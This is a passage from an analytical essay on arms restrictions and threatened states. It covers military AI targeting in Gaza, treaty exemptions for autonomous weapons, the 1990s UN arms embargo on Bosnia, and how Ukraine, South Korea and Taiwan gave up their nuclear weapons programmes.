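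It is harder to say how many people died because of the software. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and, from American operations, in Iran. These reports do not show how many victims would have survived if people had drawn up the target lists. Israeli commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept, which bombs to use and whether to strike homes. But they would have struggled to produce 37,000 names so quickly without the software, which probably increased the number of strikes they could order.

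### Whether better targeting spares civilians

Supporters of military AI answer that people make terrible mistakes without it. In April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen after officers wrongly concluded that gunmen were in their cars. Software that recognised the convoy and warned the drone crew might have saved the aid workers. Armies could also use AI to find civilians near a target or choose a smaller bomb, so Israel's claim that autonomy can serve humanitarian ends is plausible.

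In Gaza, however, the army was less careful because of how it used some of this software. Abraham describes a program that estimated how many civilians were in a house. It took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house that normally held ten. That might be right on average, but if the family had stayed, all ten would be there. In earlier operations, the army had watched houses to see who was inside.

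More accurate identification would also have prevented only a small part of the harm. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills 15 bystanders, and 10 of the strikes hit the wrong man. The strikes kill 1,510 civilians, including the 10 misidentified men. Perfect identification would prevent those 10 strikes and save 160 people. Reducing bystander deaths to five per strike, with the same errors, would save 1,000. Many real strikes killed fewer people than the limit allowed, but where the army struck and which bomb it used would still matter more than the error rate.

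Lavender's users, unlike those of an autonomous weapon, had a name and often an address for each target. Knowing who the target was did not protect the people around him, so a rule that only requires a human to approve each target would not have protected them either.

### Weighing Israeli and Palestinian lives

The fourth premise clearly holds for interceptors, because giving them up would lead to many Israeli deaths and prevent very little harm to others. Whether it holds for Lavender depends on how much the killing of low-ranking militants protected Israelis.

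The attack of 7 October 2023 allows a rough estimate of how many lives killing one militant might save. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people crossed from Gaza into Israel and killed about 1,200 people, roughly one for every five attackers. If killing a militant kept him from joining another attack with the same ratio of deaths to attackers, it would save an average of 0.2 lives. A strike at the lower of the two reported limits could kill 15 bystanders, 75 times as many.

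A defender of the strikes can reply that a militant may attack more than once, and that destroying Hamas as an organisation would prevent more deaths than this calculation counts. The law of war also compares civilian deaths with the expected military advantage instead of using a fixed ratio of lives. But these benefits would have to be very large to close the gap, unless the government gave foreign lives almost no weight.

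Israel could have kept using the Lavender software against Hamas while checking each name properly and accepting far fewer bystander deaths. The looser rules gave Israelis much less extra protection compared with that option than compared with not attacking Hamas at all, and nobody has shown that this extra protection justified the additional Palestinian deaths. Neither treaty text would have imposed these limits on targeting software.

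### Who qualifies as threatened

Israel is in real danger, but so are some of its enemies. Iran was plainly under armed attack. Israel began the war in June 2025 by bombing the country, and by late March 2026 the Israeli military said it had neutralised well over 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles and launchers, according to Lappin. Other states also claim to be defending themselves. North Korea says it needs nuclear weapons because of American hostility, and President Vladimir Putin cited the right of self-defence in the UN Charter when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

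Russia's case on autonomous weapons is also very close to Israel's. Both rely on existing law, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests". A treaty that exempted threatened states would need a way to separate these cases. The next table applies four possible tests.

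| State | Says it is threatened | UN finding of aggression against it | Weaker than its main rival | Lawful conduct in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, by the General Assembly | Yes | Mostly, despite some violations |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | Yes | No recent war to judge |
| Israel | Yes | Would depend on a contested vote | No, if the rival is Iran | No, according to a UN commission |
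| Iran | Yes | Would depend on a contested vote | Yes | Doubtful, given its cluster warheads |
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes, if the rival is NATO | No, according to a UN commission |
| North Korea | Yes | No | Yes, in conventional forces | Unclear |

Letting each state judge for itself whether it is threatened would exempt all six. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing American threats, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

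Using a UN finding of aggression as the test correctly separates Ukraine from Russia. In March 2022, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that deplored Russia's aggression. But Russia and the other four permanent members can veto any such finding in the Security Council, so a treaty would have to rely on the Assembly. The test also comes too late for Taiwan, which needs to build its defences before an attack. Taiwan also has no seat at the UN.

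Military imbalance is easier to observe in advance, and a test based on it would count both Ukraine and Taiwan as threatened. It would also count Iran and North Korea, because a state can be both weak and aggressive. The result depends on which rivals and which weapons are compared. Russia is far stronger than Ukraine but spends much less on its armed forces than NATO's members do together. Israel is stronger than Iran in the air and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but it has far fewer people and much less territory.

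A test based on conduct would deny the exemption to armies that commit serious crimes, as Russia's drone crews did around Kherson. A UN commission concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding that Israel rejected and the head of the Arab League welcomed (*Israel Special Weapons News* (2025)).

An army's conduct is relevant to whether other states should trust it with dangerous weapons, but does not show whether its country's people are in danger. Israeli families need protection from missiles whatever their government does in Gaza, and so do Iranian families whatever their government does to Israel. Conduct is a better test for exports of targeting software and attack drones than for air defence.

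### How an exemption could empty a treaty

An exemption for threatened states could spread quickly, because one country's exemption is a threat to its rival. Pakistan could claim it because of India, India because of China, and China because of the United States. India told a session in September 2026 that states "inhabit different security realities", according to a United Nations transcript. The treaty would then mostly bind states with little use for the weapons.

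States' demands also depend on which weapons they already have. Cuba insists on keeping its mines for self-defence, but another United Nations transcript shows that it called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons in the same round of talks. It has the same powerful neighbour in both cases. A government's claim to need a weapon is therefore weak evidence that its safety depends on that weapon.

Exempting types of weapon rather than states would avoid many of these disputes. A treaty could let every member keep interceptors that attack only missiles, drones and other uncrewed aircraft, so nobody would have to decide whether Israel or Iran was the threatened party. It could also restrict autonomous attacks on people by any member.

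Some threatened states would still want weapons that this exception would not cover, such as the anti-ship drones Taiwan plans to use. A treaty could let members build and store these weapons but restrict their use until an armed attack had begun. The attacked state would at first have to decide for itself whether that had happened, because it could not wait for a vote, but its exemption could lapse unless a majority of members confirmed it within a few weeks. Russia could not veto that decision, and a state that falsely claimed to be under attack would lose its exemption. A government willing to break the treaty could still do so, but it would find it harder to pass off abuse of the exemption as self-defence.

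## The arms embargo on Bosnia, 1991 to 1995

The United Nations imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia while Bosnia and Herzegovina was still part of it. Bosnia asked for an exemption through most of the three-and-a-half-year war that followed, but never got one. Unlike a treaty, which a state can refuse to sign, the embargo applied without Bosnia's consent, and Bosnia's enemies already had the weapons it needed.

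### How the embargo favoured the Serbs

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991, and fighting followed in both. On 25 September the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 713, which ordered all states to stop delivering weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia "until the Security Council decides otherwise". The Yugoslav government had itself asked for the embargo. According to *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, several observers noted at the time that the main effect would be to freeze each side's stocks, which would overwhelmingly benefit the Serbs, who dominated the Yugoslav army and, to a lesser extent, the arms industry.

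Bosnia declared independence in March 1992. About 44 percent of its people were Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), 31 percent were Serbs and 17 percent were Croats. War broke out on 6 April between the government and Serb forces that wanted much of the country for themselves. When the Yugoslav army officially withdrew in May, it left behind the soldiers who came from Bosnia, along with their weapons. Their commander, Ratko Mladić, took charge of the new Bosnian Serb army. PHDN's *The military structure, strategy and tactics of the warring factions* describes how that army kept receiving arms and supplies from Serbia across the river Drina. The Bosnian government inherited much less, because the Yugoslav army had taken away most of the equipment of Bosnia's local defence units in 1991.

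The estimates in the table come from Barber's *Muslim numbers make up for forces' lack of weapons* (1993), The Moscow Times' *Serbs Maintain Arms Superiority* and the Los Angeles Times' *Bosnia Seen as Ill Prepared for End of Arms Embargo* (1995).

| Estimate | Bosnian Serb tanks | Government tanks | Bosnian Serb artillery | Government artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber, June 1993 | About 300 | 40 | 500–600 | No total given |
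| The Moscow Times | 330 | 40 | 800 | 400 |
| Los Angeles Times, August 1995 | 450 | 45 | 800 | 80 |

On these figures, the Serbs had seven to ten times as many tanks as the government. Estimates of the government's artillery differ widely, perhaps because some analysts counted mortars and light guns. Serbia's own army had another 1,300 tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces, according to The Independent.

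The Bosnian government had more soldiers than the Bosnian Serbs. Barber put its active troops at 120,000, against about 60,000 Bosnian Serbs and up to 20,000 men from the Yugoslav army. But it lacked heavy weapons, which the embargo made hardest to get. In June 1995 its troops captured the road between the main Serb garrison outside Sarajevo and the Serb headquarters at Pale, but Serb tanks and artillery soon drove them off it. "We didn't have enough weapons to stay," a Bosnian commander told the Los Angeles Times. One foreign analyst thought the government might have suffered up to 5,000 casualties in the whole offensive.

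### Bosnia's case at the World Court

In March 1993 Bosnia sued Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, at the International Court of Justice. It accused Yugoslavia of genocide and asked for urgent orders while the case went on. The court's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (1993) sets out Bosnia's claims about the embargo. Bosnia argued that Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence, allowed it to obtain weapons and troops from other states at once. It also argued that the Security Council could not take that right away, so the embargo in resolution 713 must not apply to Bosnia.

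In April the Court ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, but said nothing about weapons. In July Bosnia asked again, this time for a ruling that it "must have the means" to protect its people from genocide. The Court refused in September, for two reasons. It had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, which did not cover a general claim of self-defence. Also, it could give urgent orders only to the two countries in the case, and Bosnia wanted a statement of its rights to use in the Security Council. The Court repeated its April orders and said it was not satisfied that everything possible had been done to prevent genocide. It never decided whether the embargo violated Bosnia's right of self-defence.

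Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge whom Bosnia had appointed to the case, thought the Court should have gone further. Lauterpacht (1993), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht*, rejected one of Bosnia's arguments, that the embargo had lapsed because the "Yugoslavia" named in the resolution no longer existed. The Council had reaffirmed the embargo several times after Bosnia became independent, so it clearly meant the embargo to cover the new state. His own argument was different:

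1. The Council's decisions override ordinary treaties, but they cannot override *jus cogens*, the small set of rules that no state or institution may set aside. The ban on genocide is one of them.
2. The embargo left Bosnia's Muslims much worse armed than the Serbs, and a UN human rights investigator had found that this imbalance contributed to the intensity of ethnic cleansing.
3. The Council had therefore, without knowing or wanting it, called on UN members to give some support to genocide.
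4. In strict logic, the embargo may have ceased to bind them as far as Bosnia was concerned.

Lauterpacht admitted that several of these steps were debatable, including how far the embargo had caused the imbalance. He proposed only that the Court declare the embargo's validity in doubt and leave the Council to reconsider the embargo. He did not think other states would have been obliged to arm Bosnia even if the embargo had lapsed.

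His argument is much narrower than Bosnia's because it depends on genocide. A country that faces an ordinary invasion, or only fears an attack, could not use it. The self-defence argument would help such countries, but the Court did not rule on it.

### The attempts to lift it

The UN General Assembly supported exempting Bosnia from the embargo. In December 1992 it urged the Security Council to consider an exemption by 15 January, according to a United Nations summary. A year later, *The situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1993) repeated the request and affirmed Bosnia's right of self-defence. It passed by 109 votes to none, with 57 abstentions. Hina, the Croatian news agency, reported that the United States and the Baltic states voted in favour, while Russia, China and every member of the European Union abstained. In November 1994 the Assembly asked again, by 97 votes with 61 abstentions,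 Hina reported.

Latvia, which had regained its independence from the Soviet Union in 1991, co-sponsored the 1993 resolution. Latvia told the UN General Assembly that if other countries could not defend Bosnia effectively, they "cannot morally deny the right of self-defence" to its people. This version of the threatened state's argument is more demanding than the ones governments usually make about military AI. It allows other countries to withhold weapons if they provide a defence that works.

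Only the Security Council could lift the embargo. On 29 June 1993, six of its fifteen members, including the United States, voted to exempt Bosnia, and the other nine abstained. The resolution failed because it needed nine votes.

The United States had already proposed exempting Bosnia from the embargo and bombing Serb forces while the new weapons arrived, a plan known as "lift and strike". Secretary of State Warren Christopher toured Europe in May 1993 to seek support for it, but Britain and France, which had troops in Bosnia with the UN peacekeeping force, refused. In 1995 both houses of Congress voted to lift the embargo without waiting for the allies, but President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill.

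Britain and France had serious reasons for their refusal. Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, warned that arming the Bosnians would create only a "level killing field". More weapons might prolong the war, and peacekeepers who stayed could become targets. If they left, the aid effort would suffer, in which the UN refugee agency was delivering about 750 tons a day on average. In the June debate, France said that lifting the embargo would disastrously interfere with peace talks in Geneva. Both governments also argued that the Council should first give its new "safe areas" a chance. These were six Bosnian towns, including Sarajevo and Srebrenica, where the UN had promised to deter attacks.

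The peacekeepers were in real danger. Serb forces took hundreds of them hostage in May and June 1995 after NATO air strikes. But this danger weakened the other half of the British and French case. Peacekeepers were supposed to protect people whom the embargo had left short of weapons, and fear for the peacekeepers' safety became a reason not to use the force this required. The Council had also authorised only about 7,600 more troops, though the force's commander had estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000.

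### Srebrenica

Srebrenica is a town in eastern Bosnia, close to Serbia. The Council declared it a safe area in April 1993, and its Bosniak defenders agreed to hand their weapons to the peacekeepers. They kept some, and the Serbs never withdrew their heavy weapons.

When Serb forces attacked Srebrenica in July 1995, the defenders asked the peacekeepers to return their weapons. According to the United Nations report, the peacekeepers refused because protecting the town was their job, not the Bosniaks'. The Dutch battalion's commander then urged the Bosniaks to leave their positions in the south, where the Serbs were advancing, because he expected large NATO air strikes, but no large strikes came. The town fell on 11 July, and over the following days Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that this was genocide and that Serbia had failed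 to prevent it.

In his report, Annan was frank about the UN's mistakes, some of them his own, since he had been head of peacekeeping at the time. He concluded that the embargo left the Serbs overwhelmingly dominant and "effectively deprived" Bosnia of its right to self-defence. He did not think imposing it in 1991 was necessarily wrong, but he argued that once Bosnia had joined the UN, the UN had "some attendant duty" to protect a member it was keeping short of weapons. Latvia had made a similar argument six years earlier.

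It is less clear that weapons would have saved the town. The military experts the UN consulted largely agreed that the defenders could not have held out for long against tanks and artillery. Annan thought the weapons the defenders had surrendered were too few and too poor to change the result, although he called the refusal to return them "particularly ill-advised". Lifting the embargo would not have brought heavy weapons into Srebrenica, because Serb forces surrounded it, but it could have helped indirectly by making the Bosnian army strong enough elsewhere to tie those forces down or break the siege.

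### The weapons that got through

Bosnia kept looking for weapons during the embargo. In May 1992, its troops surrounded a Serb column of 100 vehicles near Tuzla and captured 15,000 weapons, according to Barber. In Al Jazeera's *How a ragtag army defended Bosnia and Herzegovina against two aggressors*, a veteran said that Bosnians abroad sent money for guns and ammunition, and that hired Ukrainian pilots flew these from Croatia to an improvised airfield. Iran also sent arms through Croatia from 1994, and the Clinton administration chose not to object. Bosnian factories made mortars, ammunition and rockets. The weapons analyst Paul Beaver told the Los Angeles Times that by August 1995 Bosnia could arm all its soldiers, which it could not have done a year earlier.

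The embargo was hardest on Bosnia, the country that most needed an exemption, because most of its imported weapons had to pass through Croatia, where officials and warlords took a share or charged a fee. Bosnian Croat forces fought the Bosnian government from early 1993 until the spring of 1994, and even afterwards Croatia did not want its neighbour to become too strong. Rifles and anti-tank rockets got through, but few tanks or heavy guns did. Croatia, which had a long coast and good ports, spent more than $1 billion on black-market arms and built up about 700 armoured vehicles and more than 2,000 artillery pieces.

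### Whether lifting it earlier would have saved lives

The historians Noel Malcolm and Brendan Simms condemned the embargo, and Simms blamed the British government in particular for keeping it in place. During the war Hoare, in *Can Bosnia Resist?*, called the embargo one of three things staving off a Serb defeat. Other analysts doubted that lifting it would help, because the Serbs could attack before the new weapons were ready. Philip Gordon of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the Los Angeles Times that some people thought "there would be no Bosnians left" by then. The air strikes in "lift and strike" were meant to deal with this danger. Taiwan faces the same danger of an early attack while it builds its drones.

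The effect of lifting the embargo would therefore have depended largely on when the Security Council acted. UN and Western officials estimated in 1995 that new weapons would take at least three months to reach Bosnian soldiers and become useful.

- An exemption in May 1992, when Bosnia joined the UN, would have taken effect in late August at the earliest. By then the Serbs had captured most of the territory they would take in the war, driven about a million people from their homes and killed tens of thousands.
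- An exemption in June 1993 would have taken effect that autumn, almost two years before the fall of Srebrenica.
- An exemption in August 1995, when Congress had just voted for one, would have taken effect in November, after the fighting had ended.

Lifting the embargo could not have prevented the worst months of the war unless the Security Council had acted before the war began. The case for lifting it is strongest for the summer of 1993 or earlier. Even then, weapons had to cross Croatia, which was hostile until the spring of 1994, so a formal exemption might have brought in few of them.

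The way the war ended counts against the claim that more weapons would only have prolonged it. In August and September 1995, NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs while Croatian and Bosnian troops advanced on the ground, and a peace agreement followed in November. Annan acknowledged that the Serbs' war aims were "ultimately repulsed on the battlefield, and not at the negotiating table". Croatia's well-armed forces contributed greatly to this defeat, but because NATO was also bombing, we can't know what weapons alone would have achieved. The Croatian offensive also drove well over 100,000 Serb civilians out of Croatia. Bosniak fighters around Srebrenica had burned Serb villages in 1992, and if Bosnia had been exempted from the embargo, some of the new weapons might have been used in the same way.

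An exemption by mid-1993, backed by air strikes and by pressure on Croatia to let the weapons through, would probably have saved lives. Without that help, it would have been a gamble. The Bosnian government was willing to take it, and its people would have borne most of the risk. SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Yugoslavia (FRY)* records that the Council suspended the embargo only in November 1995, as the peace talks progressed, and lifted it in October 1996.

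### What carries over to military AI

Bosnia lacked tanks and artillery, and the embargo covered every kind of weapon. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would still have tanks, artillery, piloted drones and most AI-guided drones. Bosnia's experience is therefore weak evidence of how much such a country would lose. It is also poor evidence against joining a treaty, because a government can negotiate its terms or stay out, and Bosnia could do neither with the embargo. A limit agreed in peacetime also leaves a country years to find substitutes, while Bosnia was at war within seven months of resolution 713.

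The closest equivalent would be for exporters to stop selling AI guidance modules or their chips to both Russia and Ukraine. Russia makes its own guided drones and would keep its trained software, which it can copy at almost no cost. The transfer rules that Armenia wanted could help a country whose enemy imports its drones, but in Bosnia the victim was the side importing weapons. An export ban that treats both sides equally helps whichever side has larger stocks or its own factories, so exporters need to know which side that is before they agree to a ban.

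Some equipment would get past a ban on military AI, as some weapons got past the embargo. A guidance module or a small computer is easier to smuggle than a rifle, let alone a tank, so a country in Bosnia's position could probably get some. But it would pay more for them, and a neighbour that controlled the route could cut off the supply.

Resolution 713 also had no end date, so Bosnia's supporters needed nine votes to change it. If the embargo had expired every year unless the Council renewed it, the United States could have ended it with a veto in 1993. End dates have a drawback, because Russia or China could also veto the renewal of an embargo on an aggressor. But when the restricted country is under attack, an end date would require the governments that want to keep the restriction to find the votes for it.

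## Nuclear weapons given up under threat: Ukraine, South Korea and Taiwan

Latvia argued in the case of Bosnia that other countries could withhold weapons from a threatened state if they defended it effectively. The United States made a similar bargain with three states. It persuaded Ukraine to hand over the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left there, and stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building their own.

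The three states were left with very different protection. A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state if it is attacked, while a security assurance is a weaker promise, such as to respect its borders or consult with it. South Korea kept a guarantee backed by American troops, but Ukraine received only assurances. By the time Taiwan gave up its programme for good, it had already lost its guarantee.

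### The weapons in Ukraine and who could launch them

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the world's third-largest arsenal, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of a book by the historian Mariana Budjeryn. In *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017), Sinovets and Budjeryn used Ukrainian and American archives and interviews to work out what Ukraine could have done with the weapons.

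| Weapons in Ukraine | Number | Usefulness against Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons, for use on the battlefield | 2,883 | Russia had removed them all by May 1992 |
| SS-19 missiles, six warheads each | 130 | Could reach Moscow, but were due to wear out in 1998 |
| SS-24 missiles, ten warheads each | 46 | Could not hit anything closer than 2,700 km, so most big Russian cities were too near |
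| Bombers, with hundreds of cruise missiles | 44 | Had the weakest safeguards against unauthorised use |

Ukraine had reasons to fear Moscow. Blair (1993) recounts in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that during the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters sent a general to Kyiv to threaten that the army would move in unless Ukraine obeyed them. In May 1992 the Russian parliament declared that the 1954 Soviet transfer of Crimea to Ukraine had been illegal. But Pifer, who took part in the nuclear talks as an American diplomat, notes that Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv of a major war with Russia.

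In December 1991 the former Soviet republics agreed that Russia's president would decide on any nuclear launch "by agreement with" the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to Russia in Global Affairs. But only the Russian president had the briefcase and code needed to order a launch. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine, and the general was not supposed to obey Moscow without it. This veto depended entirely on the general's loyalty. Kravchuk wanted a device that could physically block a launch, but an engineer told him in April 1992 that Ukraine could not install one without Russia's cooperation.

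Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow controlled the central warhead stores, but Pifer remembered Ukrainian officials telling him otherwise. Budjeryn then found a memoir by a former missile commander that supported Pifer's account, and she accepted the correction. Ukrainian troops had guarded the warheads since 1992, so Ukraine could have tried to seize control of them.

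Estimates at the time suggested this would have taken six to eighteen months. The SS-24s would have been the easiest missiles to convert, because a Ukrainian factory had built them, but they had the wrong range. The bombers were more promising. Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, dismissed the coded locks on their cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time", in a 1995 book chapter that Sinovets and Budjeryn quote. So in 1991 Ukraine had no usable deterrent, but it had most of what it needed to put together a crude one.

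### What keeping the weapons would have cost

Warheads wear out, and Ukraine could not make new ones. It mined uranium but had no plant to enrich it, no plant to extract plutonium and no warhead factory. In 1993 Ukraine's space agency estimated that an enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a new control system for the SS-24s would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry estimated a further $400–500 million a year for reprocessing the material in old warheads, starting in five to ten years. Budjeryn and Sinovets (2018), in *Denuclearization Again?*, cite a Ukrainian study's estimate that the country would need five to seven years to begin enriching uranium.

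The political consequences would have been worse. Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast, and it wanted Western loans and aid. Its nuclear power stations, which provided about 30 percent of its energy, ran on Russian fuel. If Ukraine had kept nuclear weapons, it would probably have faced Western sanctions and a Russian fuel cut-off at the same time.

These costs only partly explain Ukraine's choice. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite poverty and foreign pressure, and Sinovets and Budjeryn judge that Ukraine started from a better position than any of them. They argue that Ukraine's leaders hardly thought about nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Kravchuk worried about accidents and about Russia firing missiles from Ukrainian soil. The one prominent politician who argued for a deterrent, the former missile commander Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to run it jointly with Russia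 and seemed more worried about the United States than about Russia.

There is some evidence against this view. Citing her interview with Kravchuk, Sinovets later wrote that he had apparently been interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent. But nobody has found an order to prepare one, and the chief of Ukraine's general staff said he never received such an order.

### What Ukraine was promised in Budapest

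Ukraine used the weapons to bargain. In November 1993 its parliament agreed to give up only 42 percent of the warheads and 36 percent of the missiles until it received security guarantees and compensation. Two months later Kravchuk reached a deal with the American and Russian presidents. Russia would supply reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would pay to dismantle the missiles and bombers. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

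The security promises followed in the Budapest Memorandum, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). The treaty in question is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ukraine joined as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States made six commitments:

1. to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
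2. not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter
3. not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests
4. to seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used"
5. not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state
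6. to consult if questions arose about these commitments

None of the three states promised to defend Ukraine, or even to send it weapons. The first five points "reaffirm" commitments they had already made, so only the promise to consult was new. The promise to go to the Security Council did not clearly cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia could veto anything the Council proposed.

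The word "assurances" appears only in the English text. The Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use words that normally translate as "guarantees". Ukrainians therefore had some reason to feel they had received more, but the six points are the same in all three languages, and the title did not create a duty to fight.

Russia broke the first two commitments when it seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations, but Russia refused to take part. In 2022 Russia launched its full invasion and vetoed the Security Council resolution that would have condemned it. Britain and the United States have since given Ukraine a great deal of military aid, but the memorandum did not require them to give any.

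### The debate between Mearsheimer and Miller

In the summer of 1993, the journal Foreign Affairs published two opposing articles on whether Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that it should. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reasoned as follows:

1. Russia and Ukraine were likely to clash, because they shared a long, open border, a bitter history and disputes over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet.
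2. Ukraine's army would eventually lose, because Russia was about three times as powerful.
3. No Western country would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee.
4. Only nuclear weapons could therefore deter Russia, which could never be sure that a Ukraine facing defeat would not use them.

To support the last step, he calculated that if a surprise attack destroyed all of Ukraine's bombers and 90 percent of its missiles, 18 missiles with 128 warheads would survive. If only a tenth of these warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities.

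The calculation assumes that Ukraine could launch its missiles, which it could not do in 1993. Five of the eighteen would also have been SS-24s, which could have reached Siberia but not Moscow. Without them, about eight warheads would have got through, which would still have been a catastrophe for Russia. The argument therefore holds despite the SS-24s' range, but only if Ukraine had first gained control of the weapons.

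Steven Miller of Harvard University argued against Ukrainian nuclear weapons in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in Foreign Affairs. He granted that the arguments for them were "not trivial or easily dismissable". But he doubted that they would reliably keep the peace between neighbours as close as Ukraine and Russia, or that Ukraine could build a safe force able to survive an attack. He also expected that trying to build one would worsen relations with Russia and damage the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

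Mearsheimer answered such objections by arguing that preventing a war between Russia and Ukraine mattered more than preserving the treaty. He thought Russia would protest but not attack, because it would fear that a few warheads might survive. He admitted that relying on deterrence was a "Faustian bargain", since a nuclear war would be so terrible. He accepted it because he thought the alternative was a reasonable chance of a large conventional war.

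### How the two arguments look after 2014 and 2022

Mearsheimer was right that Russia would become a danger and that nobody would promise to defend Ukraine. He was wrong that Ukraine would inevitably keep its nuclear weapons, since it agreed to give them up about six months later. He also underestimated Ukraine's army. Ukraine was still unconquered in late 2025, which *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (Chyba 2025) counted as a success of the Western response. Foreign weapons were much of the reason, however, and Ukraine's army had not deterred the invasion.

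There is evidence that trying to keep the weapons would have been as dangerous as Miller feared. When Ukraine briefly stopped handing over tactical weapons in 1992, Russian officials threatened that the ones still in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to an American intelligence document cited by Sinovets. Ukraine would have needed at least six months to gain control of the remaining weapons, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before then. Taiwan faces a milder form of this danger while it builds its drones.

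If Ukraine had got through that period safely, nuclear weapons might still not have saved Crimea. Russian troops without insignia took the peninsula in a few weeks with very little fighting. A threat to destroy Russian cities over it would have been hard to believe, because Russia could have destroyed Ukraine in return. Nuclear weapons also do not deter every attack on the countries that have them. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit air bases across Russia and destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable bombers, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*.

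The 2022 invasion is better evidence for Mearsheimer. Russia sent its army towards Kyiv to overthrow the government, and a state facing destruction might actually use nuclear weapons. A working Ukrainian nuclear force would probably have deterred that attack.

But a Ukraine that had kept part of the arsenal "would not be the same country", as Budjeryn put it. It would have been poorer and more isolated than the Ukraine of 2022, and Russia might have attacked it in the 1990s. So Mearsheimer judged the long-term danger better than most people did at the time, but Miller's advice was better for Ukraine in 1993. Ukraine needed a stronger promise and had little chance of getting one.

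Many Ukrainians now regret the exchange. Support for nuclear weapons rose to about 49 percent in 2014, from an earlier peak of 33 percent in 1994. In *Nuclear Disarmament of Ukraine*, Volodymyr Horbulin, a former head of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, calls the renewed debate groundless and says it helps Russia. His warning fits the present better than the past, because a new programme would give Russia a pretext for further attacks and could end Western support for Ukraine.

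### How the United States stopped South Korea's programme

American troops helped South Korea survive a North Korean invasion between 1950 and 1953, and the two countries then signed a defence treaty. President Park Chung-hee began to doubt American protection in 1969, when President Richard Nixon said Asian allies should supply most of the soldiers for their own defence. By 1971 Nixon had withdrawn about 20,000 troops. Park started a secret nuclear weapons programme, and his government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

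In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The test led American officials to examine purchases like Park's much more closely. They pressed France and Canada not to supply sensitive equipment and threatened to block the financing of a South Korean power station. In December 1975 the American ambassador asked whether South Korea was willing to risk its whole partnership with the United States. South Korea cancelled the French plant the next month. When suspicions remained, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned in May 1976 that the United States would review every part of the relationship if the work continued.

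Some of the programme did continue. President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops gave South Korea a new reason to want its own nuclear weapons, but he suspended the withdrawal in 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power after Park's assassination later that year, then wound down the programme while seeking President Ronald Reagan's support.

The United States had great influence over South Korea because it was already defending the country. It could offer to keep protecting South Korea if it gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and could seriously threaten to stop if it did not. South Korea kept its defence treaty with the United States and tens of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons remained there until 1991.

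Even this treaty does not automatically commit the United States to war. Each side promises to act against the common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The American troops in South Korea make the promise more believable, because a North Korean invasion would kill Americans on the first day and a president could hardly ignore that. North Korea has not invaded since, although it shelled a South Korean island in 2010, and an international investigation blamed it for sinking a South Korean warship that year, killing 46 sailors.

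### How the United States stopped Taiwan's programme

Taiwan began its nuclear programme after China tested a bomb in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that produced India's plutonium, and built laboratories where it could learn to extract plutonium. After the United States protested in 1976, Taiwan promised not to extract any. American officials were not satisfied, and in 1977 they made Taiwan dismantle its extraction equipment. Taiwan could hardly refuse, since it depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel.

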